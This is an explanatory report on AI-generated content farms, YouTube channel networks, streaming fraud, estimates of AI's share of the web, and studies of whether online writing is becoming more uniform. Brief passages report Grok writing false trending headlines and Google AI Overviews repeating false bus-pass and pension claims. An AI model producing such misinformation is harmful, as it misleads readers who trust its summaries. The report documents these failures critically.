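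Other channels paid actors to read the scripts. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) traced a network of about a dozen channels to companies run by Caleb Chan, a former finance YouTuber. Tani worked with two researchers from Riddance AI, a company that tracks machine-made content. Seven of the channels used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold", and ten used the same piece of music. One of Chan's companies, Virelox, had advertised for presenters at $26 a video. Tani also found the operation's internal dashboard through an ordinary Google search. It tracked the channels' videos and audiences, and labelled the channels "anti-Dem".

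One actor confirmed that he was paid to read the scripts and named the broker as Casgains, Chan's other company, while another said the videos expressed his own political views. Chan told Tani that Virelox was an independent publisher with more than 50 writers, editors, researchers and hosts, and that it took no money from clients for its content. Yet he had earlier boasted on X about promoting an AI company, Cluely, for payment. After the article appeared, he confirmed its details but presented himself as exposing socialists rather than chasing advertising money, according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on ‘ghost creators’* (2026). If his staff do manage every video, the network has more human involvement than a content pipeline in the strict sense.

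The dashboard shows that the operators could learn from their results, but it is harder to establish whether they changed topics accordingly. The most suggestive case is a presenter called "Felmon", whose channel attacked Trump until May, when fewer of its videos were drawing large audiences and it stopped posting. A few weeks later, the same man appeared on New York Reports, producing daily videos against Democrats. This looks like an operator switching sides to get more views, though Virelox denies any connection with New York Reports, and an actor for hire may have found another job.

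Chan also wrote on X that when 26 accounts posted the same hashtag within ten minutes, the platform's algorithm treated it as breaking news and pushed everything to trending. He said he had tested this nine times, but he published no data with the claim and mentioned no tests without the coordinated posting. He was also selling a service that promised to make clients go viral. In another post, he said his network got billions of views a month. The channels Tani and Riddance AI examined had received about 45 million views over several months, though Chan may have been counting many others.

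Investigators can also track when a whole network changes subject, which relies less on people's accounts. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) examined 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented attacks. One channel had published video descriptions that still contained a language model's suggestions for further edits. In the summer and autumn of 2025, several of the channels focused on Armenia and Azerbaijan. They then switched together to Ukraine, and some later switched to Iran.

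DFRLab considers the channels' shifts between conflicts consistent with operators testing which ones attract the most engagement. The news also changed over those months, which could explain some of the shifts, particularly towards Iran. It explains the turn to Ukraine less well, because that war had been going on throughout, yet several channels that had rarely covered it made it a main subject and dropped Armenia and Azerbaijan altogether. DFRLab inferred the motive from the timing, without seeing the operators' audience figures or instructions.

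### A kitten meets a shark in trainers

One of the closest documented cases to the full loop is that of Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old student in the Philippines who makes short videos in which a cartoon kitten has an absurd misadventure while its muscular father looks on. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* reports that he uses ChatGPT to draw the characters and KlingAI to animate them. His best month was May 2025, when he earned $9,000. He says his income that month was "supercharged" because he had added characters from "Italian brainrot", a set of popular AI-generated figures that includes a shark in Nike trainers and a ballerina with a coffee cup for a head.

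After one set of machine-made characters became popular, a creator named Garilao put them into more machine-made videos and earned money from them. The views seem to have come largely from people, though nobody appears to have audited them. Garilao chose the topics himself rather than leaving the choice to software, and he says he thinks up stories until he finds one funny. He made one or two clips a day and spent one or two hours on each, much more human attention than AutoBait involved.

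The claim that the brainrot characters caused the increase also comes from Garilao. Without figures for his earnings and output in the months before and after, an outsider cannot separate the characters' effect from that of a few lucky videos. At one or two clips a day, $9,000 is about $145 to $290 for each clip he made that month, or less if older clips were still earning.

A program could easily copy what he did by reading a list of popular characters, inserting one into a prompt and uploading the result. If one did, the case would be a complete cycle of the publishing loop. Investigators have publicly documented each step, but in different businesses.

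### What one item has to earn

The figures in these investigations help explain why operators publish so much. AJ Kohn, a search consultant interviewed by 404 Media, used sites he runs to estimate that some automatic sites earn $20 per thousand views, or two cents a view. The table applies both this rate and the earlier illustrative rate of half a cent per view to four kinds of item.

| Item | Cost | Views needed at 2¢ each | Views needed at 0.5¢ each |
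|---|---|---|---|
| NewsEngine article | about 4¢ | 2 | 8 |
| AutoBait slideshow, 56 slides | $2.24 | 112 | 448 |
| Demand Media article, 2009 | $17.70 | 885 | 3,540 |
| Virelox video, presenter only | $26 | 1,300 | 5,200 |

The first cost comes from an advertisement by NewsEngine, which sells automatic news sites and promises 25 to 30 articles a day for about $1. The AutoBait cost is DoubleVerify's figure of four cents a slide multiplied by the number of slides in the longest slideshow it found. All four costs leave out what the operator spends on attracting visitors. Income per view on YouTube may differ considerably from Kohn's figure for websites. AutoBait may also earn more from each visitor, since a slide could carry eight advertising banners that refreshed every few seconds.

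Most items fail, so an operator also needs to know how often one has to succeed. If failures earn nothing, the share of items that must be hits is

s = c / (v × r)

where c is the cost of an item, v the number of views a hit receives and r the income per view. Suppose a hit gets 10,000 views at two cents each, and so earns $200. The operator of the Virelox channels would then need a hit from at least one video in seven, and Demand Media from one article in eleven. AutoBait would need one slideshow in 89. A NewsEngine customer could break even with one article in 5,000.

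Whole sites can be disposable for the same reason. Kohn thought an automatic site could easily receive 500,000 clicks before Google caught on, which would earn about $10,000. That would pay for 27 sites like the one 404 Media bought, not counting later running costs, so an operator could make a small profit even if only one of the 27 succeeded. Chan took a similar view of his channels, writing on X that the business was "diversified" and that no single problem would bring it down. He added that he had lost 95% of his channels in January.

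Publishing more articles also makes a rare hit more likely. If each article has a 1 in 500 chance of a hit, the chance of at least one among n articles is 1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ. That is about 2% a day for someone who publishes ten articles daily and 63% for someone who publishes 500, as the journalist in Manach's account did. At four cents each, 500 articles cost $20, which 1,000 views would earn back. The formula assumes that each article's success is independent of the others', but this isn't true of several versions of one story, because readers who don't care about the subject will probably ignore all of them.

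Demand Media forecast the income from a title before paying anyone to write it. At four cents an article, publishing is cheaper than forecasting, so an operator can skip the estimate and see which articles attract readers. The operators Manach describes crowd around trends, even though publishing this way should in principle make it easier to try obscure subjects. They probably do so because Discover can send an enormous number of readers to a few articles, and a trending subject seems the most likely to be chosen. Koebler told NPR, for its report on Garilao, that the aim was to win "the algorithmic lottery".

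At Kohn's estimate of two cents a view, the 50 million monthly page views that Brown Brothers Media advertised would be worth about $1 million a month. The $2 million that Manach says two operators made in three months would require about 100 million views, or more than a million a day on a single site. Either that site was extraordinarily popular or its pages earned well over two cents a view.

### When the platform writes the story

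When several outlets cover the same news, Google Discover can now group their articles into a "trending topic" with a headline written by Google's AI and a picture from one of the outlets. Readers who tap the headline get an AI-written summary. Android Authority's *Does this headline even matter?* (2026) reports that Google confirmed in January that it would keep the feature after a trial, saying it had been good for user satisfaction. According to the article, many of the headlines were confusing or misrepresented the stories beneath them.

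*Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that by the end of June Google had gone further and begun replacing some publishers' links with short AI-written posts, though these still appeared only sporadically. In one example, Google grouped 14 publishers that had covered Jennifer Lopez's appearance at an Ariana Grande concert. One article was about her outfit, another about a dig at Ben Affleck and a third about her relationship with her daughter, but readers saw a single summary that didn't fit all the articles. Google later told Tobitt that readers could still open the full list of links.

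Google controls the feed, so it doesn't need expired domains or a spark. But its trending topics depend on several outlets covering the same thing, and the bus pass story shows that dozens of sites can carry the same made-up story. If Google's filters let such sites into a group, its model could summarise machine-made articles as though they were independent reports. This risk is inferred from how the feature works, and neither Tobitt nor Android Authority describes a case of it.

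X had trouble with a similar feature in 2024, when its chatbot, Grok, began writing headlines for trending topics based on users' posts. In early April, Grok generated a false headline that Iran had struck Tel Aviv with missiles. Later that month, it generated one that the basketball player Klay Thompson had been accused of throwing bricks through people's windows. Fans had been joking about his missed shots, which they call bricks. The jokes were popular and written by people, so a filter for bots would not have caught the error.

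In September 2025, Meta opened Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos. Viewers can remix a video they like into a new one. A person still decides which clip is worth copying, as Garilao did with the shark, but the software now has a button for making the copy.

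## How much machine-made content there is, and who engages with it

Headlines about AI filling the internet can refer to three quantities: the share of published content that is machine-made, the share of attention that machine-made content receives, and the share of that attention that comes from people. These can differ widely. On the music service Deezer, fully AI-generated tracks account for more than half of uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3% of plays, according to Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. Deezer classes most of those plays as fraud.

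Researchers usually measure how much machine-made content there is by running detection software on samples of pages. They measure attention with panels of volunteers, advertising records or sales. To estimate how much of that attention comes from people, they mostly depend on platforms' own fraud detection, which outsiders can rarely check.

### How far to trust a detector

AI-text detectors look for statistical patterns typical of language models. They make two kinds of error: false positives, where they flag human writing, and false negatives, where they miss machine writing. Let p be the true share of machine-written items, a the share of human items the detector wrongly flags, and b the share of machine-written items it catches. The share of flagged items that people actually wrote is then

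a(1 − p) / (a(1 − p) + bp)

In an example from *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026), 5% of websites are machine-written, and a detector catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the others, so about one flagged site in six is a mistake. Detectors also tend to misclassify text that appeared often in their training data as machine-written, which is why the paper's own method flagged htmlbible.com, a site that hosts the Bible.

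A percentage for the whole web is easier to get right than a verdict on one page, because researchers can correct it. If the detector flags a share q of all items, then

p = (q − a) / (b − a)

Researchers can estimate how often a detector wrongly flags human writing by testing it on pages published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, nearly all of which people wrote. They can estimate how often it catches machine writing by testing it on text they have had models write. Suppose a detector flags 10% of all pages and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. The true share of machine-written pages is 11.4% if the detector catches 80% of them, and 18.4% if it catches only half.

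Detectors can quickly become worse at recognising machine-made sites. In a study by He and Govindan, an open-source detector recognised nearly all the test sites they made in 2025 with Wix's AI website builder. After Wix overhauled the builder in September 2026, the researchers made 67 more sites, and their method recognised none. It also missed sites written by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. A commercial detector, Pangram, caught all the new Wix sites, but using it for the whole study would have cost over 300 times as much. A graph of machine-made content based on a cheap detector may therefore level off just because the writing models have improved.

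Disagreements between detectors also show that a single detector's verdict on a page is weak evidence. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared Pangram's free and commercial versions, which agreed on 96% of pages. But if each version flagged 5.5% of pages (an assumed figure), they would agree on about 90% by chance, and with 96% agreement, each would flag only about 64% of the pages the other flagged.

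### New pages and old ones

The highest recent estimate comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract traffic from search engines. Graphite sampled 55,400 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and averaged the results of three AI detectors. It estimated that AI had mainly written 49.9% of the articles published in the first quarter of 2026, and that the share had stayed near half for over a year. An earlier version, *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, used a single detector that wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT. Its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

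Bestvater and colleagues sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. A study by He and Govindan classified whole sites using 15 pages from each, which cut the share of human-written sites wrongly flagged as machine-made to 0.12%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages and corrected for false positives and false negatives, with separate estimates for different kinds of page.

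| Source | What the researchers counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Graphite | English articles published in January–March 2026, mainly AI-written | 49.9% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, with signs of AI writing or editing, July 2026 | 35% |
| He and Govindan | English sites first archived in January–July 2026, mostly machine-written | 20.9% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with enough text, AI-written or AI-edited, August 2026 | 24% |
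| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, with signs of AI writing or editing, July 2026 | 10% |

The first three rows cover recent material, and the last two cover everything still online. Only 10 to 15% of the pages that Bestvater and colleagues sampled had a publication date in their code, so the 35% figure describes only dated pages, which may not be typical.

The last two rows are hard to reconcile, because both teams used Common Crawl and the same free detector. The gap is even wider for English pages alone, where Visokay and colleagues put the AI share at 33%. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, about 42% of the archive. Even if none of those short pages contained AI writing, leaving them out would raise Pew's 10% only to about 17%, assuming English pages resemble the rest. Pew's team also did not correct for machine writing that the detector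 missed, and gave the detector each page's full text, which usually includes menus and footers. These choices probably explain much of the remaining gap, though neither team reports testing that.

Sources also disagree about the trend. Graphite finds a plateau among new pages, while Visokay and colleagues find that growth across the whole web sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since then. The AI share of the whole web can keep rising after the share of new pages levels off, but the rise should slow. For example, if a fifth of all pages were replaced each year and half of the new ones were AI-written, the AI share of the whole web would rise by 8.4 points in a year from a starting point of 8%, but by only 6 points from 20%.

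The most likely explanation is that much of the recent growth lies outside the articles Graphite counts. Visokay and colleagues sorted domains by how many important sites link to them and found that the two least-linked groups accounted for about four-fifths of the increase. Those groups include the websites of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder. A study by He and Govindan likewise found that many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and other local businesses.

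The percentages in the table are far above the share of the web that content pipelines produce, because they include pages such as a plumber's model-written "About us" page. The study by He and Govindan found some likely pipelines. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and carried more than 290,000 posts in total. Each site covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one invented author with a generated portrait. None of these studies looked at how topics were chosen.

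### Lists of sites

Counts of AI content farms measure the businesses in question more directly, but they depend heavily on who does the counting. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, announced in March that it had found more than 3,000. Pangram's software picks out candidate sites, and NewsGuard's analysts remove those flagged by mistake. The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information* gives the exact count as 3,006, more than double the figure of a year before, with 300 to 500 new sites a month. By July the list had 3,749 sites, according to Jordaan. That is an increase of about 190 a month, below the earlier rate, unless Jordaan's figure was already out of date.

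Manach and his colleagues at Next had by then listed more than 15,000 sites in French, about 1,500 in English and some 130 in Spanish. Next has mostly searched in French, so these counts are not evidence that French has ten times as many such sites as English. The list also includes sites that are only partly machine-made. Manach judges a site by who owns it, how fast its authors publish and whether those authors exist. He doesn't use detectors because he considers them too prone to error.

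Manach told Jordaan that fewer than 300 people or companies had launched over three-quarters of the sites. Some owned more than 10,000, mainly to improve other sites' search rankings by linking to them. One owner can therefore add thousands of entries to a list even if nobody reads the sites.

### What search engines and feeds put in front of people

Links give a rough measure of which pages people are likely to see. Averaged over the snapshots since 2019, the most-linked group of domains in Visokay and colleagues' study held about 4% of pages, but someone following links at random would spend 30% of their time there. In August 2026, AI text appeared on 11.6% of that group's pages, compared with 27.5% in the least-linked group. Someone following links at random would therefore see less AI text than the overall figure of 24% suggests.

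He and Govindan searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025, and for 43.8% of them, at least one of the first ten results led to a mostly machine-written site. Bing ranked these sites barely lower than others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11. Graphite says its own research found AI articles largely absent from Google and ChatGPT, so search engines may differ in how often they show such articles. But Manach told Jordaan that in the summer of 2025, machine-made sites were almost 20% of the 1,000 news sites that Google's Discover feed recommended most.

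Kapwing, which makes video-editing software, tested what YouTube recommends to a new account. *Where AI slop fits into algorithmic visibility* (Price, 2026) reports that low-quality AI videos appeared repeatedly in the test and made up a substantial portion of the recommendations, but gives no percentage. Without a viewing history, a recommender relies on what users in general engage with, so the test reflects a newcomer's first feed much better than a long-time user's. It also doesn't measure whether people would watch the videos YouTube recommended.

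### Sixteen million visitors, for about a minute

The best evidence on human readers comes from Médiamétrie, France's audience-measurement company. It has a panel of 20,000 people whose computers, phones and tablets automatically record the sites they visit. Because the panellists are real people, bots don't inflate the results the way they can inflate a site's own traffic counts.

*Mesurer l'impact des Sites Gen IA* (Krug and Manach, 2025) used the panel to measure the audience of 231 machine-made news sites that Next had identified. In October 2025 these sites had 15.7 million visitors, 24.5% of the French population. Together, they would have been the country's eighth most visited news site.

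Their share of attention looks much smaller when measured in time. The last row of this table shows daily visitors multiplied by the time each one spent.

| Per day, October 2025 | Machine-made sites | News sites | Machine-made as % of news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visitors | 1.73 million | 17.25 million | 10% |
| Pages viewed | 4.36 million | 170.8 million | 2.5% |
| Time per visitor | 1 min 15 s | 11 min 14 s | 11% |
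| Total time | 36,000 hours | 3.23 million hours | 1.1% |

The total averages a little over four minutes per visitor for the month, across 15.7 million visitors. A pipeline that earns money from page views would depend on the second row, not the last. This fits He and Govindan's findings that mostly machine-written sites were less likely than others to offer subscriptions or newsletters, and seemed to rely on one-off visits.

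Just before 77% of visits, the panellist had been on a Google site other than Gmail. Krug and Manach point out that they recorded the order of the sites and not the clicks, so some of those people may have arrived another way. Still, the figure is consistent with what operators say about depending on Discover. Visitors were also older than readers of ordinary news, with people aged 65 or over making up 43% of the daily audience, compared with 35% for news sites. Most visitors (84%) also went to a news site on the same day.

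Next chose the 231 sites from the 8,900 it knew of because Discover had recommended them heavily. The study therefore undercounts the total audience and overstates the typical site's popularity. Even among these sites, 87% of those that panellists visited had fewer than 250,000 visitors a month.

Manach told Jordaan that the monthly audience had reached 23 million by April 2026. Part of the increase may come from measuring more sites. Médiamétrie and Next had been planning to extend the measurement to about 8,800 sites, and Jordaan doesn't say how many the new figure covers.

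### Advertising requests and sales

DoubleVerify, the company that exposed AutoBait, has published more recent figures. Flynn and Fischer (2026) report in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* that monthly ad requests from low-quality AI sites rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. A page sends an ad request each time it has an ad space to fill.

One visitor can trigger many requests. If a page has eight ad spaces that each reload every ten seconds (an interval invented for illustration), a visitor who stays for the French average of 75 seconds triggers 64 requests, and 13 million such visits would produce the whole September figure. A bot that loads the page can do the same. The series also grows whenever DoubleVerify, which sells protection against these sites, gets better at recognising them. The series can't show what share of advertising the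 sites receive without the number of requests on the rest of the web.

DoubleVerify's yearly comparison suggests that the number of these sites has grown faster than their traffic. In the second quarter of 2026, DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many sites as a year earlier but only four times the traffic, so the average site's traffic fell by about a fifth or more.

AI-generated models made up one in six of those on offer at CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models used in games and printing, but brought in only one dollar in every 90, according to *The Economy Has Spoken* (Tangermann, 2026). The average model made without AI earned about 18 times as much as the average AI model. Some of that gap may exist because AI models are cheaper, or newer and have had less time to sell. Purchases of AI models were growing, but more slowly than uploads. In a survey, 20% of customers said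 they had tried AI and found it not good enough.

Sales are a much better measure of human interest than views, because a bot's purchases cost its owner money. Few pipelines can use sales, since most publish free content.

### Plays without listeners

Deezer's figures are unusual in covering all three quantities on one service. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the company was receiving nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day in the summer of 2025, about 20% of uploads. Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) put the daily number at almost 75,000 in April, and by June it was about 90,000. AI tracks' share of plays was 1–3% in both April and October, a range too wide to show whether listening had grown.

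Detection is less of a problem for music than for text. Deezer's software searches the audio for traces that music generators leave, and the company says it wrongly flags fewer than one human-made track in 10,000. That error rate would hardly affect a total of 90,000. Deezer also says the software misses only two AI tracks in 1,000, but Michigan Public noted in 2025 that the software could detect only the output of certain tools and that uploaders could evade it. Deezer licenses the software to other companies, so it too has a commercial interest in these figures.

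Deezer keeps every track it identifies as AI-generated out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists, and Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) gives this as the reason for the low share of plays. The low share therefore doesn't show that listeners reject the music, and it could be much higher on a service that recommended AI tracks like any others.

Deezer found that up to 85% of the plays AI tracks received in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% of plays across its whole catalogue. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) explains that the fraudulent plays probably came from bots. It adds that Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties by each artist's share of all plays, so anyone who can fake plays can take money from the royalty pool. Uploaders who use bots need tracks for them to play,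 which AI can generate cheaply.

If 85% is typical, plays of AI tracks by people make up only 0.15 to 0.45% of all listening on Deezer. The true figure could be higher, because "up to" implies that the bot share was sometimes below 85%, or lower if some bots escaped detection.

### What this means for a pipeline that reads play counts

Suppose a pipeline picks its next style of song from a list of the most played tracks, and the list includes a generated track with 10,000 plays and a recorded one with 4,000. At Deezer's average fraud rates, people account for about 1,500 of the generated track's plays. Fraud on tracks not identified as AI works out at 6 or 7% of plays, so people account for more than 3,700 of the recorded track's plays. The pipeline would copy the generated track, even though people played the recorded one more than twice as often. On average, an AI track needs about six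 times as many plays as another track to have been played as often by people, but the share of fake plays on an individual AI track may be anywhere from none to all.

Ignoring AI tracks would leave most fraudulent plays in the data. AI tracks account for at most about a third of Deezer's fraudulent plays, an estimate that combines the 2025 fraud rates with AI tracks' 2026 share of plays. The rest go to tracks that Deezer hasn't identified as AI, so bot plays can still affect a chart made up entirely of human musicians.

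Royalties would be a better signal, because Deezer calculates them without the plays it considers fraudulent. But an operator sees royalties only for its own tracks, so it has to use public counts to learn what is working for everyone else.

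## Whether public writing is becoming more alike and less accurate

Many people worry that public writing is becoming more uniform and contains more falsehoods. Counts of machine-made pages and their visitors can't test either worry because they don't show how those pages differ from the ones people write. Writing could become more uniform because models write alike whatever the subject, or because pipelines that follow the same trend signals choose the same subjects. Most studies don't separate these causes, and nearly all the evidence concerns the way models write.

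### How researchers measure sameness

Researchers usually measure how alike texts are by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaging the cosine similarity of every pair. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1. If the average rises over the years, they report homogenisation.

They can also count words and phrases. The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. Another measure is how often the same four-word phrases appear in different texts. For the spread of topics, researchers can calculate an effective number,

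N = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is topic i's share of the texts. Three equally common topics give 3. If one topic has 80% of the texts and two others have 10% each, N falls to 1.9, although all three topics are still there.

Individual texts can become more varied while the collection becomes less so. In the experiment described in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), AI suggestions raised the type-token ratio, a measure of vocabulary variety, in essays by Indian participants and left it unchanged in essays by American participants, but the two groups' essays became more alike. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that almost all studies find a narrower vocabulary in machine-written texts, though a collection of such texts could still cover many subjects.

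### Better stories, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some had no help, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing about the help. Stories by writers who could ask for five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story into a book. The least creative writers gained the most.

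The stories also became more alike. When writers could request one idea, a story's similarity to the average of the others in its group rose by 0.87 points out of 100. The unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the rise was about 11% of their range. Each rater read only six stories, so they could hardly have noticed that an idea was common in the whole set. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by taking the suggestion but the collection loses variety.

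Writers who do more of the work themselves may avoid becoming more alike. In *Who Thinks First?* (2026), essays that people wrote with AI help were about as varied as unaided ones, while essays written by AI alone varied 64% less. A content pipeline is much closer to AI writing alone.

Francisco Castro, Jian Gao and Sébastien Martin built a mathematical model of when people accept a system's first output. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *AI from AI*, users in the model weigh how closely the output matches their intentions against the effort of correcting it. Users with common preferences accept the first output, others revise it, and those with the most unusual preferences write for themselves. Suppose, for illustration, that preferences are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the first output is at 5, and everyone within 2 points accepts it. Then 40% of users publish the same thing. If correcting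 the output became easier, so that only users within 1 point accepted it, the share would fall to 20%.

The researchers therefore recommend making systems easier to steer, and warn of a "death spiral" if later models learn from the systems' default output. Easier steering would do little for a pipeline whose operator publishes whatever the model produces, because nobody is trying to steer it.

### Whether different models give the same answers

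Running pipelines on several models might not make their output much more varied, because different models can give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and sampled 50 answers per request from each. In the 25 models they report in detail, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two of Alibaba's Qwen models returned exactly the same sentence.

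Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same request will resemble each other. They measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so a score in that range doesn't show that two models had the same idea. But this doesn't explain all of the similarity Jiang and colleagues found. Even with settings meant to increase variety, 61% of their pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32% of the pairs that expressed different ideas.

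In a fresh test with 15 newer models, 80.5% of metaphors about time mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team reports human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few responses for three prompts but left them out because they suspected language models had written most of them. Without a human comparison, we can't tell whether the models give less varied answers than people or have just learned what people usually say.

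Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompts asking for unexpected imagery reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers, but the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. An operator could probably get somewhat more varied articles by rewording the prompt, but blogs that use the same plugin template all send much the same prompt.

### Web pages, forums and code since 2022

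Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled English web pages first archived between August 2022 and May 2025. Pages with AI-written or AI-assisted text were 33% more similar in meaning to one another than other pages were, with an average similarity score of 0.070 compared with 0.053. Both scores are very low, so two AI pages picked at random still had little in common. Average similarity across all pages was also higher in months with more AI text.

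Across 33 monthly samples, the amount of AI text was not significantly correlated with either uniformity of style or the rate of factual errors. With that few samples, a correlation has to exceed about 0.34 to be significant. The correlation for style was 0.24, so the test could have missed a modest effect. The correlation for errors was slightly negative, which doesn't suggest that errors rise with the amount of AI text.

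*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, the complexity of writing varied less in Reddit stories, computer science abstracts and local news from the American company Patch. AI use predicted later falls in variety for stories and abstracts, but not for news. These predictions are fragile. The Reddit test fitted about 40 coefficients to 63 months of data. The Patch test had even fewer months, so its failure to find a link is weak evidence that none exists.

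Their experiment is more convincing. When models polished human-written texts, the spread in complexity fell by 21 to 50%, while the meaning mostly stayed the same.

In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*, Liu (2026) withdrew a finding reported three months earlier, in August 2026, that conservative users of two Reddit forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while progressive users had not. The embedding model gave longer comments higher similarity scores regardless of their content. Conservatives' comments had shrunk from about 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then stopped shrinking, which looked like a break in the similarity trend.

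Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that cutting the same comments from 150 words to 10 changed their measured similarity by eight times the supposed homogenisation effect. On two technical sites run by Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, the same method made users' writing appear to grow more alike because answers had become longer. Once the researchers controlled for length, neither Reddit nor the technical sites showed the reported homogenisation. Doshi and Hauser's result held up under the same checks with three embedding models, so the problem lies mainly in comparisons over time.

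Some studies find changes in wording but not in substance. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, found that code submitted to programming contests on Kaggle became more alike line by line, but the approaches to the problems did not. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports that changes in the encyclopedia's style largely match the changes language models make when they revise its articles.

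*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined 44 years of papers from a conference on human–computer interaction and found that vocabulary widened. Shared four-word phrases became about a tenth more common from 2021 to 2025, but the rise began before ChatGPT, and the figure fell back in 2026. Researchers adopt AI unevenly and edit what it writes, which probably explains why their writing did not become more alike overall. Pipelines that publish without review lack these checks on similarity.

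### The same voice or the same topics

A rise in average similarity can mean that people are discussing the same event, each in their own way. Liu and Shu tried to separate this effect from more uniform writing on Reddit by isolating the main theme that each week's comments shared. This theme explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity between comments on different threads in one forum and 44% in the other. Similarity jumped after major political events and returned to normal by the sixth week, but there was no jump when they removed the main theme.

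Pipelines that use the same trend signal should produce a shared agenda of this kind, but there seems to be no published measurement of this in news or video. A direct test would calculate the effective number of topics on machine-made sites each day, compare it with the number on other news sites, and check whether changes follow a particular trend signal.

The closest evidence concerns which topics models mention when the prompt doesn't specify them. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked models from eight families for the best responses to climate change and sorted the answers into 48 topics. They compared each family before and after post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, to see which solutions became more or less prominent. A model specialised in climate questions kept a broader range. This matters more for a pipeline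 that asks a model what to write about than for one that takes its topics from a list.

Other studies show that many sites carry the same stories but do not establish why. *Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (2025) describes one cluster of 885 sites whose top stories were about the Kardashians. It also identifies 338 supposedly local sites that belong to one company, Metric Media, and carry algorithmically generated articles. Sites with a common owner or supplier can form such clusters even if none of them uses trend signals to choose topics.

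What people read does not necessarily narrow when sites publish a narrower range of articles. In *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), readers with an AI search tool for news read slightly more widely, and the effective number of topics across all their reading rose from 54.0 to 55.5. The tool helped people find existing articles, so the result is not evidence about which articles publishers would choose to write.

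### The bus passes

In autumn 2025, dozens of sites carried a false story that Britain was changing the rules for free bus passes, which many older people use. According to Waugh, one version said the change had started on 5 November, and an estimated 1.85 million people saw it in Google Discover. Similar false stories appeared at web addresses that suggested an events business and a school.

The date given for the change varied. *UK Bus Pass Rules 2025–26* (Lisa, 2025), a page at an Indian college's web address, gave it as 27 October and attributed the change to a "Public Transport Accessibility and Sustainability Reform Plan 2025", which appears to be invented. *New UK Bus Pass Rules Take Effect November 13*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, promoted a third version published elsewhere.

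By December the rumour itself had become a topic. *5 Shocking UK Bus Pass Changes For 2025* (2025) appeared on an unrelated Brazilian site, promising to separate real changes from misinformation. Three days later, *Major UK Bus Pass Changes In December 2025* (2025) made a similar promise on another unrelated site. Nobody has established who or what wrote them. But a pipeline that followed the story's popularity would plausibly publish this kind of page, because a false claim that frightens people also makes them search for whether it is true.

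Similar claims have appeared in Google's own AI Overviews, the summaries it places above search results. *People will not need to ‘re-verify’ their bus passes from October*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes an Overview stating that new rules from October would require stricter proof of age and residency. Waugh (2025), in *Google promotes fake content to millions on Discover news platform*, reports that false claims about the state pension age also appeared in AI Overviews. Journalists have repeated false claims too, including the invented French story about car inspections mentioned earlier.

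The operators probably chose these subjects because real newspapers had done well with them. Malcolm Coles, a consultant who helps publishers find readers, told Waugh that stories about pension rules reliably drew clicks for British publishers, so spammers had copied the subject. If he is right, the operators took the topic from popular articles written by people and used software to produce a more alarming version.

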